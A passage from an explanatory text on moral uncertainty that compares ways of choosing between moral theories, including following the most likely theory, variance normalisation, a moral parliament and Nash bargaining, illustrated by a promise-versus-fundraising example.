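Averaging over candidate goals requires a common scale, as averaging over a person's successive selves did. In the kitchen example, one can at least ask how much the owner would dislike the new colour compared with how much she might like it. Such comparisons are harder to make between moral theories.

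Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday but could raise money for a hospital instead. She gives a probability of 0.6 to a theory on which only well-being matters and 0.4 to one on which keeping promises matters most:

| Option | Well-being theory | Promise theory |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money all day | 10 | 0 |
| Help the friend all day | 0 | 10 |

Raising money has an expected value of 6 and helping has 4. Doubling the promise theory's numbers gives another representation of the same theory, but helping then has an expected value of 8 and becomes the better option.

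The simplest solution is to follow the most likely theory, which here means raising money. This needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake under each theory. It also depends on how finely the theories are divided. If the well-being theory is split into two versions with probability 0.3 each, the promise theory becomes the most likely and she should help her friend, although her confidence that only well-being matters hasn't changed.

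MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, favour normalising by variance when theories have no common scale. Each theory's numbers are divided by their standard deviation, so that all the theories' scores are equally spread out, and the option with the highest expected value is chosen. Doubling a theory's numbers also doubles their standard deviation, so it doesn't change the result. With only two options, this method always selects the one the likelier theory ranks higher. With three, it can select a compromise. Suppose she can also help in the morning and raise money in the afternoon, which scores 8 on the well-being theory and 7 on the promise theory. After normalisation, splitting the day has an expected value of 1.78, against 1.39 for raising money and 0.95 for helping.

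The spread of a theory's scores depends on which options are included. Nobody would choose an option that scores −20 on the well-being theory and 5 on the promise theory. But if that option replaces the compromise, it widens the spread of the well-being theory's scores so much that helping now beats raising money, by 0.98 to 0.48. Measuring variance over a fixed, wide range of options avoids such reversals, but someone still has to choose the range.

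Bostrom (2009) proposed a different approach, a parliament of moral theories, which he called "a kind of metaphor" and admitted was under-determined. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) prefer a version in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and an option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. If the delegates simply vote for their favourites, the woman has a 60 per cent chance of raising money and a 40 per cent chance of helping. The well-being delegates then expect 6 on their own scale and the promise delegates expect 4 on theirs. Splitting the day would give them 8 and 7, so both groups do better by agreeing to vote for it, and they can see this without comparing their numbers with each other's.

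When no compromise is available, this parliament decides by chance. Other rules give other results, so if the largest party decides everything, for example, the parliament follows the most probable theory. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) replace the metaphor with bargaining theory. A standard solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, chooses the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every product, so the choice stays the same, but it does depend on what happens if the parties fail to agree.

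Variance normalisation and the parliament both stop a theory from gaining influence merely because its numbers are larger. This is useful when the numbers are arbitrary, but it is a weakness when one theory does imply that more is at stake. If both theories agree about how bad a day of toothache is, the agent can use that day to set a common scale, as with the nobleman's younger and older selves, and maximise expected value directly.
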